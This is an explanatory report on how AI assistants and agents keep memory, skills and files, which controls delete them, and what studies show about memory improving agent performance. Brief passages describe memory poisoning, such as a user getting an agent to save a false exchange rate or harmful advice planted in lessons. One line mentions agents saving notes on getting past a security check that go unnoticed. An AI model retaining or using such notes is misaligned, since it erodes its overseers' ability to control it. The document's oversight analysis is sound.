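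Suppose an assistant saves five entries a day and deletes each one a fixed time after creating it. Once the first entries start to expire, the number of live entries stays at

N = 5 × T

where T is the period in days. A 30-day period leaves 150 live entries, and Gemini's default of 18 months would leave about 2,740. Choosing 36 months would double that, and with no limit the total would grow by about 1,825 a year. Gemini's period actually applies to stored chats, not to saved instructions.

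Enterprise customers can set a retention period of 30 days or more for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. Otherwise, Anthropic keeps their chats indefinitely. A retention period that covers chats also applies to members' memory outside projects if the organization has the new Claude experience. Anthropic then deletes a memory entry once it has gone longer than that period without an update.

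A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an entry has the same probability p of an update every day, and Claude deletes it after n days in a row without one. Let E(k) be the average time until the entry first goes k days without an update. To get from k − 1 quiet days to k takes one more day, and with probability p an update arrives on that day and the count starts again from zero. This gives

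E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + p E(k)

Starting from E(0) = 0 and solving for n days gives

E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

The table uses a 30-day retention period and, again, five new entries a day. The last column gives the number of live entries once entries expire as fast as they are added.

| Daily chance of an update | Average life of an entry | Live entries in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 days | 150 |
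| 5% | 73 days | about 370 |
| 10% | 226 days | about 1,130 |
| 20% | about 11 years | about 20,000 |

Doubling the daily chance of an update from 10% to 20% makes an entry last almost 18 times as long, because an entry updated about every five days rarely goes 30 days without an update. Under this rule, a company could set the shortest retention period Anthropic allows and still have entries that last for years.

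These figures are only illustrative. Real updates come in bursts while a project is active and stop when it ends, so few entries would keep the same chance of being updated for 11 years. Claude can also remove parts of an entry, so a long-lived entry about a client might lose an old phone number but keep last week's decisions.

A retention period that restarts with each use removes abandoned projects and keeps active ones. This helps a company clear out outdated information, but it does little to stop an assistant from getting steadily better at something its user works on every week. A fixed period would be a stricter limit if the assistant couldn't copy old entries into new ones with new dates. Consolidation does something close to such copying whenever it rewrites old information into a current summary.

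Small differences in the retention rule can determine whether the sales method stays in memory. If Claude revises the entry on the last day of every month, a 30-day period might delete it when two revisions are 31 days apart, but a 90-day period never would. If the method is already correct and Claude only reads the entry, the retention period doesn't restart, so the entry expires even though the employee relies on it every month. Claude might then save the method again the next time the employee explains it.

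Anthropic keeps projects indefinitely by default, and a retention period for chats doesn't delete chats inside a project. If an employer sets a separate period for projects, sending a message restarts the clock but viewing the project doesn't. Project memory lasts as long as the project. An employee who prepares the sales report in a project every month could therefore keep the method in project memory for years, even if company policy deletes ordinary chats after 30 days.

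Some products don't yet delete stored data after a set period. Claude Tag, which works in Slack, keeps its transcripts and memory until someone takes an action that deletes them, and Anthropic doesn't apply an organization's custom retention period to either during the beta.

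## Files, skills and shared memory kept by agents

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer on which it can run code. A chat assistant that remembers the sales method can explain it or apply it to figures the user pastes in. An agent would probably write a script that carries out the method and run it again the next month. The script may contain nothing personal, so few people would think of deleting it for privacy, but it helps the agent repeat the task more than any note about the user does.

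Companies usually store such files separately from chat memory and give them their own controls. A user can therefore reset an assistant's memory without affecting its ability to produce the report.

### Gemini Spark's remote computer

Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer and recurring tasks, runs code on a remote computer and saves files there for later sessions, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. The files include code and Markdown (.md) text files. Google warned in August 2026 that they can also contain sensitive information from connected apps. A separate remote browser keeps cookies, so Spark can stay signed in to websites.

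To produce a monthly sales report, Spark might download the orders from an online shop, write a script, and save an .md file noting that two product codes changed in June. The next month, it could reuse the script, the note and a browser already signed in to the shop.

Spark's settings have two delete buttons. One signs Spark out of every site in the remote browser, and the other clears the remote computer, including the script and the note. Google may delete the browser data automatically to protect the user's privacy, but it doesn't mention automatically deleting files on the remote computer.

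Both buttons leave Spark's tasks, schedules and skills in place. If last month's task thread contains the method, Spark could presumably write the script again.

Turning Spark off clears both the browser and the computer and pauses the schedules. It doesn't delete tasks, threads or any files that Spark created or changed elsewhere, such as a spreadsheet in Google Drive. If the user turns Spark back on, the schedules resume automatically. The monthly sales report would start running again, though the first run would need a new script.

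Gemini's chat controls don't affect these files. Turning off Keep Activity or deleting the activity record doesn't change the remote browser or computer. Spark works only with Keep Activity on, so a user who turns that setting off loses access to Spark, but the script stays on Google's computer. If a user cancels their Google AI Ultra subscription, Google turns off their skills but doesn't delete them, so they work again if the user resubscribes.

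### Memory stores in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service for developers building agents on Anthropic's models. Each session, or run of an agent, starts with an empty context by default. To carry information between sessions, a developer can attach a memory store, which Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes as a collection of text documents. The developer decides what happens to the store, and users of the finished product have only the controls the developer builds for them.

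An attached store appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent works. Anthropic's software adds a note to the agent's instructions giving the folder's location and purpose. The agent reads and changes the documents in the folder with the same tools it uses for other files. In the earlier formula, P(selected) therefore depends partly on whether the agent opens the right file.

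A store can hold 10,000 documents and a session can have eight stores, so an agent could have access to up to 80,000 documents, far more than would fit in its context window. The agent needs only the few relevant to its task.

Developers can give an agent read-write access (the default) or read-only access. With read-only access, the file system rejects writes, so the limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organization and a read-write store for each user. A company could put its approved sales method in the shared store and each manager's preferred layout in a personal one.

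Several agents can use one store at the same time, and changes by one agent reach the others. If one agent discovers that dates in a ledger are written day first, fifty others can use that information the next day. They can also all pick up a mistake that one agent saves. In chat memory, what one person teaches an assistant usually helps only that person, except in shared projects.

Read-only access also makes an agent easier to test. If testers run it with the same stores that customers will use, and no agent can write to them, the stored part of s stays as it was during the test unless a developer edits the stores directly. But an agent that can't learn from its own work loses much of the benefit of memory. Rakuten credits the feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors, which shows why companies would be reluctant to make every store read-only.

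### The audit log and what deletion leaves

Every change to a document creates a new version, and these versions form an audit log. Each version records the time and kind of change and identifies who or what made it, which can be an agent's session, a person, or a program using the developer's credentials. When an agent makes the change, the log identifies the session but not the person who started it, according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*. If an employee persuades an agent to save a false exchange rate, the developer can trace the change to the session but then has to work out who was responsible.

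Deleting a document doesn't delete its earlier versions, which a developer can use to recreate it. Anthropic keeps each version for at least 30 days unless the developer deletes the whole store.

Archiving a store makes it read-only and prevents new sessions from using it, and developers can't reverse this. Only deleting the store removes all its documents and their versions, according to Anthropic's *Memory Stores*. Transcripts of past sessions remain until someone deletes them too. If the customer runs the sandbox on its own machines, its software also downloads a copy of each store, so the customer may have to delete those copies as well.

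Redaction removes the contents of an old version but keeps the record that a change took place. Anthropic suggests it for leaked passwords and for users' deletion requests. Developers can't redact the current version of a live document, so they first have to write a clean version or delete the document.

### Rolling back to an earlier version

Suppose an agent saves the correct sales method to a memory store on 1 October. On 8 October, another session changes "month-end rate" to "daily rate". On 20 October, a third session adds a useful tip to export the ledger before noon. The file now has three versions. On 25 October, an accountant notices that the totals are wrong.

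The developer can then restore the right method in four steps:

1. List the file's versions. The record for version 2 shows that the rate changed on 8 October and identifies the session, so the developer can check why the agent changed it.
2. Retrieve the text of version 1.
3. Add the tip from version 3 by hand, since version 1 doesn't contain it.
4. Save the result as an ordinary update, because the service has no separate restore command. The store records it as version 4 and keeps the other three in the history.

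An agent might change the file while the developer is editing it. To avoid overwriting that change, the developer can send a hash, a short code calculated from the text they last read, with their update. If the file has changed since then, the hash won't match and the store will reject the update.

Anthropic always keeps the recent versions of a live document but may delete older ones after 30 days, so version 1 might have been gone if the accountant had noticed the error in late November. Companies that want a longer history have to export it.

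Rolling back the file doesn't correct the reports that agents prepared with the wrong rate. An agent that is mid-session may already have read version 2 and still have "daily rate" in its context window. If version 2 contained a client's bank details, they stay in the history until the developer redacts that version or Anthropic deletes it.

The same steps would remove an unwanted improvement, such as notes on getting past a security check. But nobody has a reason to check the log when an agent gets better at its task, as they would if an accountant spotted a wrong total.

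### Consolidation with a human check

Agents add to a memory store one session at a time, so it gradually fills with duplicates and contradictions. A developer can clean it up with a process Anthropic calls a dream. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the developer supplies one existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. Claude copies the store, reads the transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights. The job usually takes a few minutes to a few hours.

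A dream writes its result to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. The developer can read the new store, correct it, and attach it to future sessions, or delete it and keep using the old one. If a dream fails or the developer cancels it, a partly written store remains, which the developer also has to delete.

Developers can give general instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off problems. Requests to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, so a developer who wants to correct the exchange rate has to edit the new store directly.

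A dream can turn separate incidents into a method. Suppose three agents each fail to export the ledger on the first of the month and succeed a day later. No single agent has enough evidence to see a pattern, but a dream that reads all three transcripts could write one note, "export on the second". Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) promotes dreaming for this purpose. In tests by the legal AI company Harvey, its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold.

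When Anthropic launched dreaming in May 2026, developers could let it update memory automatically or review the changes first. With review, an agent can't use a new note until a person has approved it. ChatGPT and Claude users, by contrast, can correct what their assistant has derived from their chats only after it has saved the information.

The value of this review depends on how carefully the person reads. If a dream rewrites 500 documents and the reviewer spends one minute on each, the review takes more than eight hours, so many companies would probably check only a sample. Reading the notes one at a time also makes it hard to notice a dangerous procedure spread across several of them, because each step may look harmless.

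Rejecting a dream doesn't delete the transcripts it was based on, so a later dream could produce the same conclusion unless the developer excludes those sessions.

### Skills in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

A user who wants to keep the sales method permanently could turn it into a skill. OpenAI describes a skill as a way to save the "how" once. A skill usually has a short description that helps the assistant recognize when to use it, a file with the steps, and any templates or examples the work needs.

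In early December 2026, OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* listed skills as available to eligible Business, Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu accounts. ChatGPT can help write a skill during a chat and then ask the user to install it. Once the user installs the skill, ChatGPT can use it automatically when it seems helpful.

OpenAI manages skills on a separate page and doesn't include them among the sources for ChatGPT's memory, so turning off or deleting memory shouldn't affect them. For example, someone could explain a sales method in a chat, save it as a skill, and later delete both the chat and the memory. ChatGPT would still have the complete method.

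Members with the right permissions can also publish a skill to the whole company workspace or install it for colleagues. Administrators can see how often people used each skill in the past 30 days, download skills, and delete a skill for everybody, though downloaded copies remain. For developers who use skills through its API, OpenAI also keeps numbered versions of each skill. Deleting the skill deletes all of them.

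Gemini Spark can combine skills. In Google's example, it rebooks a room and sends a confirmation, using one skill for booking travel and another for writing emails. Users manage skills in Gemini's Skills Manager. The Memory setting concerns past chats, so it doesn't appear to cover skills.

Anthropic recommends skills for multi-step procedures in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude loads a skill only when the user calls for it or when it seems relevant, so a long procedure doesn't take up space in every session. Anthropic doesn't mention skills in its description of a memory reset.

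### Memory in coding agents

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in Claude Code. The user writes instructions, such as which command runs the tests, in a file named CLAUDE.md. Claude writes its own notes, called auto memory, about things like build commands and the causes of past errors. Auto memory was on by default in June 2026. At the start of each session, Claude loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (around 4,000 words of English) of these notes.

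Claude Code stores both CLAUDE.md and its auto memory notes as ordinary files, and users can turn auto memory on or off separately. Auto memory notes for one code repository (the folder that holds a project and its history) don't load in another. When users share CLAUDE.md with their team through the repository, each colleague gets a copy on their computer, and deleting the file later doesn't remove it from the repository's history.

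Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default but keeps auto memory. If Claude finds out why a sales script fails on leap days and saves the answer to auto memory, Claude Code deletes the transcript a month later, including any confidential figures in it, but keeps the answer. This improves privacy without making Claude less capable.

To remove the notes, the user can run `claude purge`, which deletes a project's transcripts and auto memory. It first lists everything it will delete and asks for confirmation. The list doesn't include CLAUDE.md or skills. The purge also doesn't appear to delete the memory of subagents (helpers that Claude starts for part of a job), which is in a separate folder.

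OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had memory off by default in May 2026. When the user turns it on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then extracts useful points in the background, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. It removes passwords and other secrets from these notes before saving the notes as files on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes another feature that builds memories from what is on the user's screen. The user can pause this feature before a meeting.

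Codex has separate settings for using memories and for generating them, so a user can turn off either one alone. Users can also make this choice for a single conversation. Another setting stops Codex from generating memories from conversations in which it searched the web or used outside tools, which helps keep text written by strangers out of its memory.

Codex's memory settings are separate from ChatGPT's, although both products are in the same desktop app. In *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, Vaughan (2026) advised developers to check both, because ChatGPT's settings control its dreaming system, while Codex has its own configuration file. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, the two products also keep separate histories.

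*Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, April 2026) describes one command that deletes the Codex memories matching a search and another that deletes them all. *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, a Chinese technical article, reports that "Reset all memories" empties the memory folders but leaves old conversations in place and memory switched on. Codex could then extract the same lessons from those conversations again, as ChatGPT can from old chats, unless the user turned off memory generation or deleted the conversations.

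The article also lists skills among the files that Codex writes when it consolidates memories. If the article is right, some skills are a kind of derived memory that the user never wrote or installed. The reset would then remove any of these skills that Codex keeps in its memory folders.

### Claude products outside the shared memory

Resetting Claude's account memory also removes what Cowork and Claude Duet saved there. When Anthropic describes a reset, it doesn't mention Claude Tag or Claude Science, which keep their own memory. If a user taught Claude Tag a sales method, a reset would probably leave it there.

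### Files in ChatGPT's Library and ChatGPT Work

ChatGPT automatically saves eligible files to its Library when users upload or create them. Some accounts now see Library as part of a feature called Space. The storage limit runs from 512 megabytes on the free plan to 100 gigabytes on Pro. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a file saved in Library, according to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*.

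Turning Memory off doesn't delete these files, and the user can still attach one to a chat. To delete a file, the user removes it from the Library. Where the Library has a Trash folder, they can restore the file for up to 30 days, or empty the folder to make the deletion final. Anything ChatGPT quoted from the file may remain in chats. OpenAI keeps files uploaded to a custom GPT until the user deletes the GPT.

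In Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, opening or reusing a Library file doesn't restart its retention period. If a company keeps files for 90 days, a checklist saved on 1 March expires on 30 May even if an employee uses it every week, though the employee could upload it again. Anthropic's rule for memory entries is less strict because each update restarts the retention period.

Shlok (2026) explored ChatGPT Work, which has replaced the earlier ChatGPT agent, from the outside in the summer of 2026. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* reports that each task has its own folder on a cloud computer, where the agent can write scripts and build databases that are still there when the user returns to the task. An uploaded file exists both in this folder and in the Library. Changing one copy doesn't change the other, so deleting the Library copy may leave the working copy in the folder.

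Shlok found no stated retention period for these folders. The agent doesn't look through other tasks' folders unless the user tells it to. A script from March could therefore help with a new task in September, even if ChatGPT's memory contains nothing about it. The agent can't edit the profile that ChatGPT's memory system builds of the user.

### Export and import between services

Importing an exported copy of memory can undo a reset. If a user exports Claude's memory, resets it, and then imports the file, Claude should have most of the same notes again.

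Google accepts memory and past chats from other assistants and saves them in the user's Gemini activity. Deleting that activity removes them from Gemini, but not from the assistant they came from. In Claude, turning memory off for an organization doesn't remove memory entries from its data exports.

Skills are easier to move because several tools use the same Agent Skills format. A skill written for ChatGPT can work in another company's agent with little or no change. Instruction files are becoming portable as well. In June 2026, Claude Code read AGENTS.md, a file that Codex and other coding agents use, only if the user linked it to CLAUDE.md. By November, it could read AGENTS.md directly.

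When a ChatGPT user shares a scheduled task, the recipient gets its instructions but not the sender's saved memories, chat history or local files. The recipient does get anything the sender has written into the instructions, such as a sales method.

### Which control removes each item

The table covers the latest documented controls, from April to December 2026. The second column refers to the memory switch or reset for ordinary chats.

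| Stored item | Does the chat memory control delete it? | What deletes it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark, files and code on the remote computer | No | "Delete remote code execution", or turning Spark off | Tasks, threads, schedules and skills |
| Gemini Spark, saved sign-ins in the remote browser | No | "Delete remote browser data", or turning Spark off | Data in the user's own Chrome browser |
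| Claude Managed Agents, one document | No | Deleting the document, and redacting its old versions | Old versions for at least 30 days if not redacted; session transcripts |
| Claude Managed Agents, a whole store | No | Deleting the store | Session transcripts; any store that a dream made from it |
| ChatGPT skill | Apparently not | Deleting the skill | Downloaded copies |
| Gemini skill | Apparently not | Deleting it in the Skills Manager | Copies in other tools |
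| Claude Code skill or CLAUDE.md | No | Deleting the file | Copies in the repository's history and on colleagues' computers |
| Claude Code auto memory | No | `claude purge`, or deleting the files | CLAUDE.md, skills and probably subagent memory |
| Codex memories | No | "Reset all memories" | Old conversations, from which Codex may rebuild them |
| ChatGPT Library file | No, though turning memory off limits its use | Deleting it from the Library, then from Trash | Quotations in chats; possibly a working copy in ChatGPT Work |
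| ChatGPT Work, files in a task's folder | No | OpenAI's help pages name no separate control | Copies in the Library |
| Claude memory from cloud Cowork and Duet | Yes, with a reset | Resetting memory, or deleting the topic | Past chats |
| Claude Tag memory | Apparently not | Deleting it in Claude Tag | Notes in Claude's account memory |
| Memory imported into Gemini | No, if the user only turns Memory off | Deleting the imported activity | The original in the other assistant |
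| Exported memory file | No | Deleting every copy of the file | Anything another assistant has already imported |

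## How much memory improves task performance

Researchers can test whether a saved script, note or skill makes an agent more capable by giving the same model the same tasks with and without it. In these tests, memory helped greatly on some tasks, barely helped on others, and sometimes made results worse.

### Measuring the gain

The quantity to measure is accumulated capability, P(W, s) − P(W, nothing). Suppose an agent prepares sales reports for 50 shops, and gets 30 right with no notes and 40 right with notes from earlier months. Its success rate rises from 60% to 80%, so its accumulated capability is 20 percentage points.

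Some researchers report a normalized gain, which divides the gain by the most the agent could have gained:

(80% − 60%) / (100% − 60%) = 50%

For pass-or-fail tasks, the normalized gain equals the share of errors that memory removed. Here it was 50%, because the number of wrong reports fell from 20 to 10. An agent that improved from 96% to 98% would also have a normalized gain of 50%, so a percentage reduction in errors means little without the starting rate.

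An agent with memory often also gets better instructions or more computing time, and either could explain a higher score. To isolate the effect of memory, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the agent with versions that have no memory, the full history in the prompt, ordinary retrieval, or the same amount of computing without the memory system. Dong, Wei and colleagues point out in *SkillBuffBench* (2026) that two attempts at a task are no longer independent tests if the second can use notes from the first.

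The effect on performance also depends on what is remembered. A note that a manager likes short bullet points helps the agent tailor a sales report to that manager, while a note on how to convert the currencies helps it get the report right for anyone who asks. OpenAI's recall tests use facts about the user, so ChatGPT could get a perfect score on them without getting better at programming. Most of the experiments below tested memory of methods or of facts about the agent's working environment, such as how a database stores prices.

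### Notes that models write for themselves

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave models a file for strategies and code. The models used the file when answering each question and revised it as they went, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers compared this with a plain prompt and with a version that had the same detailed instructions but an empty file. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its memory results are for the version that also retrieved similar past questions.

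| Model and task | Plain prompt | Detailed instructions, empty file | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Game of 24 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o, balancing equations | 50.0 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, balancing equations | 44.8 | 56.4 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o, AIME math exams, 2020–24 | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME math exams, 2020–24 | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 |
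| GPT-4o, engineering questions | 53.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried every combination, saved it, and used it for almost every later puzzle. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand, so its memory contained nothing very useful.

On the math exams, Claude scored 33.9 points higher than with the plain prompt, but 23.4 of those points came from the instructions and only 10.5 from memory. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from memory on the same exams. The huge gains from memory came on tasks where one saved program solved every question. Most work is more varied, though a monthly sales report is fairly close to that kind of task.

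Memory also made answers longer. On the 2024 exam, Claude averaged 494 tokens with the empty file and 1,831 with the highest-scoring version of memory. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did worse on that exam with memory than with the plain prompt, apparently because it solved too few problems to save good notes.

Two later papers tested memory in agents. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had a model keep a list of lessons and change individual entries instead of rewriting the whole list each time. It tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had agents write short strategies after both successes and failures. Its tests included WebArena, where agents complete tasks on websites, and SWE-Bench-Verified, where they fix problems in real software.

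| Study and model | Tasks | Score without memory | Score with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | AppWorld, easier set | 54.2% | 65.8% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7% | 46.3% |
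| Ouyang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-Bench-Verified | 54.0% | 57.4% |

The weights stayed fixed throughout, and the agents learned without seeing correct answers on the test tasks. DeepSeek scored 59.5% after also building up lessons on a separate set of practice tasks, and 56.1% without that practice.

An agent in AppWorld can tell whether its code ran, which helps it decide what to save. When Zhang and colleagues removed such feedback from a task of labeling financial documents, memory lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. When the correct answer was available after each question, memory raised accuracy to 76.7%. On another financial task, memory raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the answers.

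Notes from failed attempts also helped. On WebArena's shopping site, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with notes from its successes, and 49.7% when it also had notes from its failures. The notes helped even though the model that judged whether each attempt had succeeded was right only 72.7% of the time.

On AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues' lessons more than doubled the text the model processed per task, from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens, although caching cut the price of most of it. Ouyang and colleagues' agents needed fewer steps, for example 8.3 instead of 9.7 on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that count excludes the work of judging each attempt and writing the notes.

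### Results with newer models

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on six series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has confusing names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so an agent that remembers how the database works should improve as it goes. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

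The researchers ran each system with its past experience and again with a fresh start on every question. They then averaged the normalized gain over the six series.

| Model and form of memory | Normalized gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in the prompt | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4, notes retrieved by Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
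| GPT-5.4, full history in the prompt | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full history in the prompt | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad kept by the model | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4, Zhang and colleagues' list of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. It learned the most when predicting sales and tracking radio signals, and very little when playing poker, doing epidemiology or working on a codebase. The margins of error are several points wide, so small differences between systems mean little.

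Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the full history works better than purpose-built memory systems. It did beat the notepad and the list of lessons, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched it at the same cost. Suzgun and colleagues had found the opposite a year earlier. On the 2024 math exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.7% with the full history and 50.0% with edited notes. Newer models are probably better at finding what they need in a long prompt.

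If so, old chats could be as useful to an assistant as the memory it builds from them. However, each series in this test had only tens of tasks. Months of work wouldn't fit in a prompt, so the assistant would have to search for the relevant parts.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that the best amount of memory also depends on the model. On a hard set of agent tasks, notes raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 73.3% to 83.1%, but the much smaller Gemma-4-31B gained nothing overall. The Opus figure is from the best of several memory settings, so it probably slightly overstates the benefit.

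The paper advises developers to expect memory to "convert near-misses", not to make a model succeed at tasks it can't do at all. This would support an inability argument, because a model that failed a dangerous task completely would probably still fail it after months of taking notes. But the advice is based on notes a model distilled from its own work, and notes from a human expert can do more.

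### Skills written by people

The idea of a skill library goes back at least to Voyager (2023), an agent that explored Minecraft. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Voyager stored working pieces of code for later use. Most of the recent tests concern skills that people wrote.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills that experts had prepared. A skill could explain how to do a type of task but couldn't contain the answer to the test task. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code went from 43.0% to 61.2%, and GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 46.8% to 66.5%.

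The average gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points. It was 11.6 points in software engineering, where models already know the usual methods. On seven cybersecurity tasks, the success rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. Agents solved one task, which involved detecting network intrusions, 81.5% of the time with skills and never without them.

These averages are probably too high for skills in general, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The researchers also didn't run a control with irrelevant text of the same length. But extra text alone is unlikely to explain the gains, since the longest and most exhaustive skills improved results by only 0.7 points.

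A skill needn't use many tokens. In a study of hundreds of thousands of public skills, the main instruction file had a median length of about 1,200 tokens.

Skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered success rates by 8 to 12 points compared with no skills. Some skills contained mistakes stated confidently, and in other cases the agent never found the skill it had written. This result is consistent with the gains from self-written notes in the earlier studies, because here the agents wrote their skills before trying the task and had no experience to record.

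An agent with both skills and memory may not get the full benefit of each, since they can contain the same method. Dong and colleagues designed *SkillBuffBench* to measure this overlap. It will run 11 current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in four agent programs. Each model will work with no skill, with a skill picked by a person, and with a skill library it has to search, in each case with memory on and off. With four tasks and three repeats, that makes 3,168 runs. When memory is off, each run gets a new session and folder, and nothing it writes carries over to later runs. By November 2026, they had published the design but no results.

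### What Anthropic's customers reported

The most impressive figures come from two companies that use Claude Managed Agents. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, reported 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency in a customer quote that Anthropic published. Harvey found in its own tests that completion rates rose roughly sixfold.

Both companies' results appear to be about methods. Rakuten's agents learned to avoid past mistakes, while Harvey's remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools.

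Anthropic gives no starting rate for Harvey or Rakuten. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means that Harvey's agents originally completed at most about one task in six. They might have gone from 5% to 30%, or from 15% to 90%. A 97% reduction in Rakuten's first attempts with errors would leave errors in 1.5% of attempts if half had contained them before, or in 0.06% if 2% had.

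Anthropic also doesn't describe the tasks, say how many there were, or explain what counted as an error. Readers can't tell whether the companies ran both versions at the same time or compared results before and after a launch, in which case the model or the instructions might also have changed. A company announcing a product also chooses its most successful customers as examples.

Still, large gains are plausible for agents that repeat similar jobs and keep running into the same obstacle. GPT-4o's results in Game of 24 show how much one good note can help such agents. The customer figures are much weaker evidence that memory helps with varied work.

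### When memory makes results worse

An agent can perform worse with bad notes than with none. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when a model using the *Dynamic Cheatsheet* method rewrote its whole memory after every task. After 60 tasks, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. In the next rewrite, the model accidentally erased most of its notes while summarizing them. Only 122 tokens remained, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model scored without any memory.

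The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which repeatedly consolidating an agent's memory first improved its results, then made them worse than those of an agent with no memory. The harm came from accumulated rewrites rather than any single bad note. Commercial assistants also rewrite memory when they consolidate it, though they may have protections that the research system lacked.

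Agents can often tolerate a few bad notes. Zhang and colleagues added harmful advice to DeepSeek's lessons on the financial labeling task. With bad advice at every fifth step, accuracy was still 76.1%, compared with 70.7% without memory. It fell below the no-memory score, to 66.7%, only when they added bad advice at every step.

Notes can also become outdated. When the database changed halfway through Asawa and colleagues' test, agents often kept relying on what they had learned earlier, where an agent without notes would have checked the database. They did this even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

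A memory with gaps can make an agent repeat its mistakes. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested this with Battleship, a game in which players fire at squares on a hidden grid. When the memory left out earlier shots, a competent model kept choosing the same best opening move and fired at only 2.8 different squares per game. A weaker model fired at 16.5 different squares because its choices were more erratic.

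Remembered preferences can cause a different problem, over-personalization, in which an assistant brings up irrelevant facts about the user, repeats itself, or tells users what they want to hear. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested for this with 1,700 cases and found it was widespread once assistants had memory. The available fixes helped only a little and often made the assistant worse at using preferences when it should. Such replies might annoy or mislead users, but they are little evidence of whether the assistant has become better or worse at a technical task.

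### What remains after erasing the notes

A reset experiment needs a third measurement, taken after the deletion. The share of the gain that survives is

(P(after reset) − P(W, nothing)) / (P(W, s) − P(W, nothing))

In the invented sales example, the agent succeeded 60% of the time without notes and 80% with them. If it still succeeded 75% of the time after a reset, perhaps because it could search old chats, it would have kept three quarters of the gain.

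Cloos and colleagues came closest to measuring how much memory improves task performance. They put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours without assigning them a goal. The island had blocks to stack, a rock and a ring. The agents explored and saved what they learned in text files. The researchers then gave each agent an hour to reach a specific goal, and compared the group with 13 agents that ran the same model but had empty memory files.

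Experience helped with three of the four goals. When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the 13 new agents. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. They were also more likely to succeed in throwing a block onto it. The two groups did about equally well at building one tall tower.

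The researchers next chose three experienced agents and erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each agent's memory files. They ran the original and edited versions five times on each goal.

- One agent had learned that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks. Without that note, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other goals stayed about the same.
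- Another had learned to jump before throwing, which sends a block much higher. Without that note, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest point instead of 60 seconds. It also got more objects up there in a separate task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.
- A third wrongly believed that it had to build towers by throwing blocks, because placing them was unreliable. It built taller towers once the researchers erased that belief.

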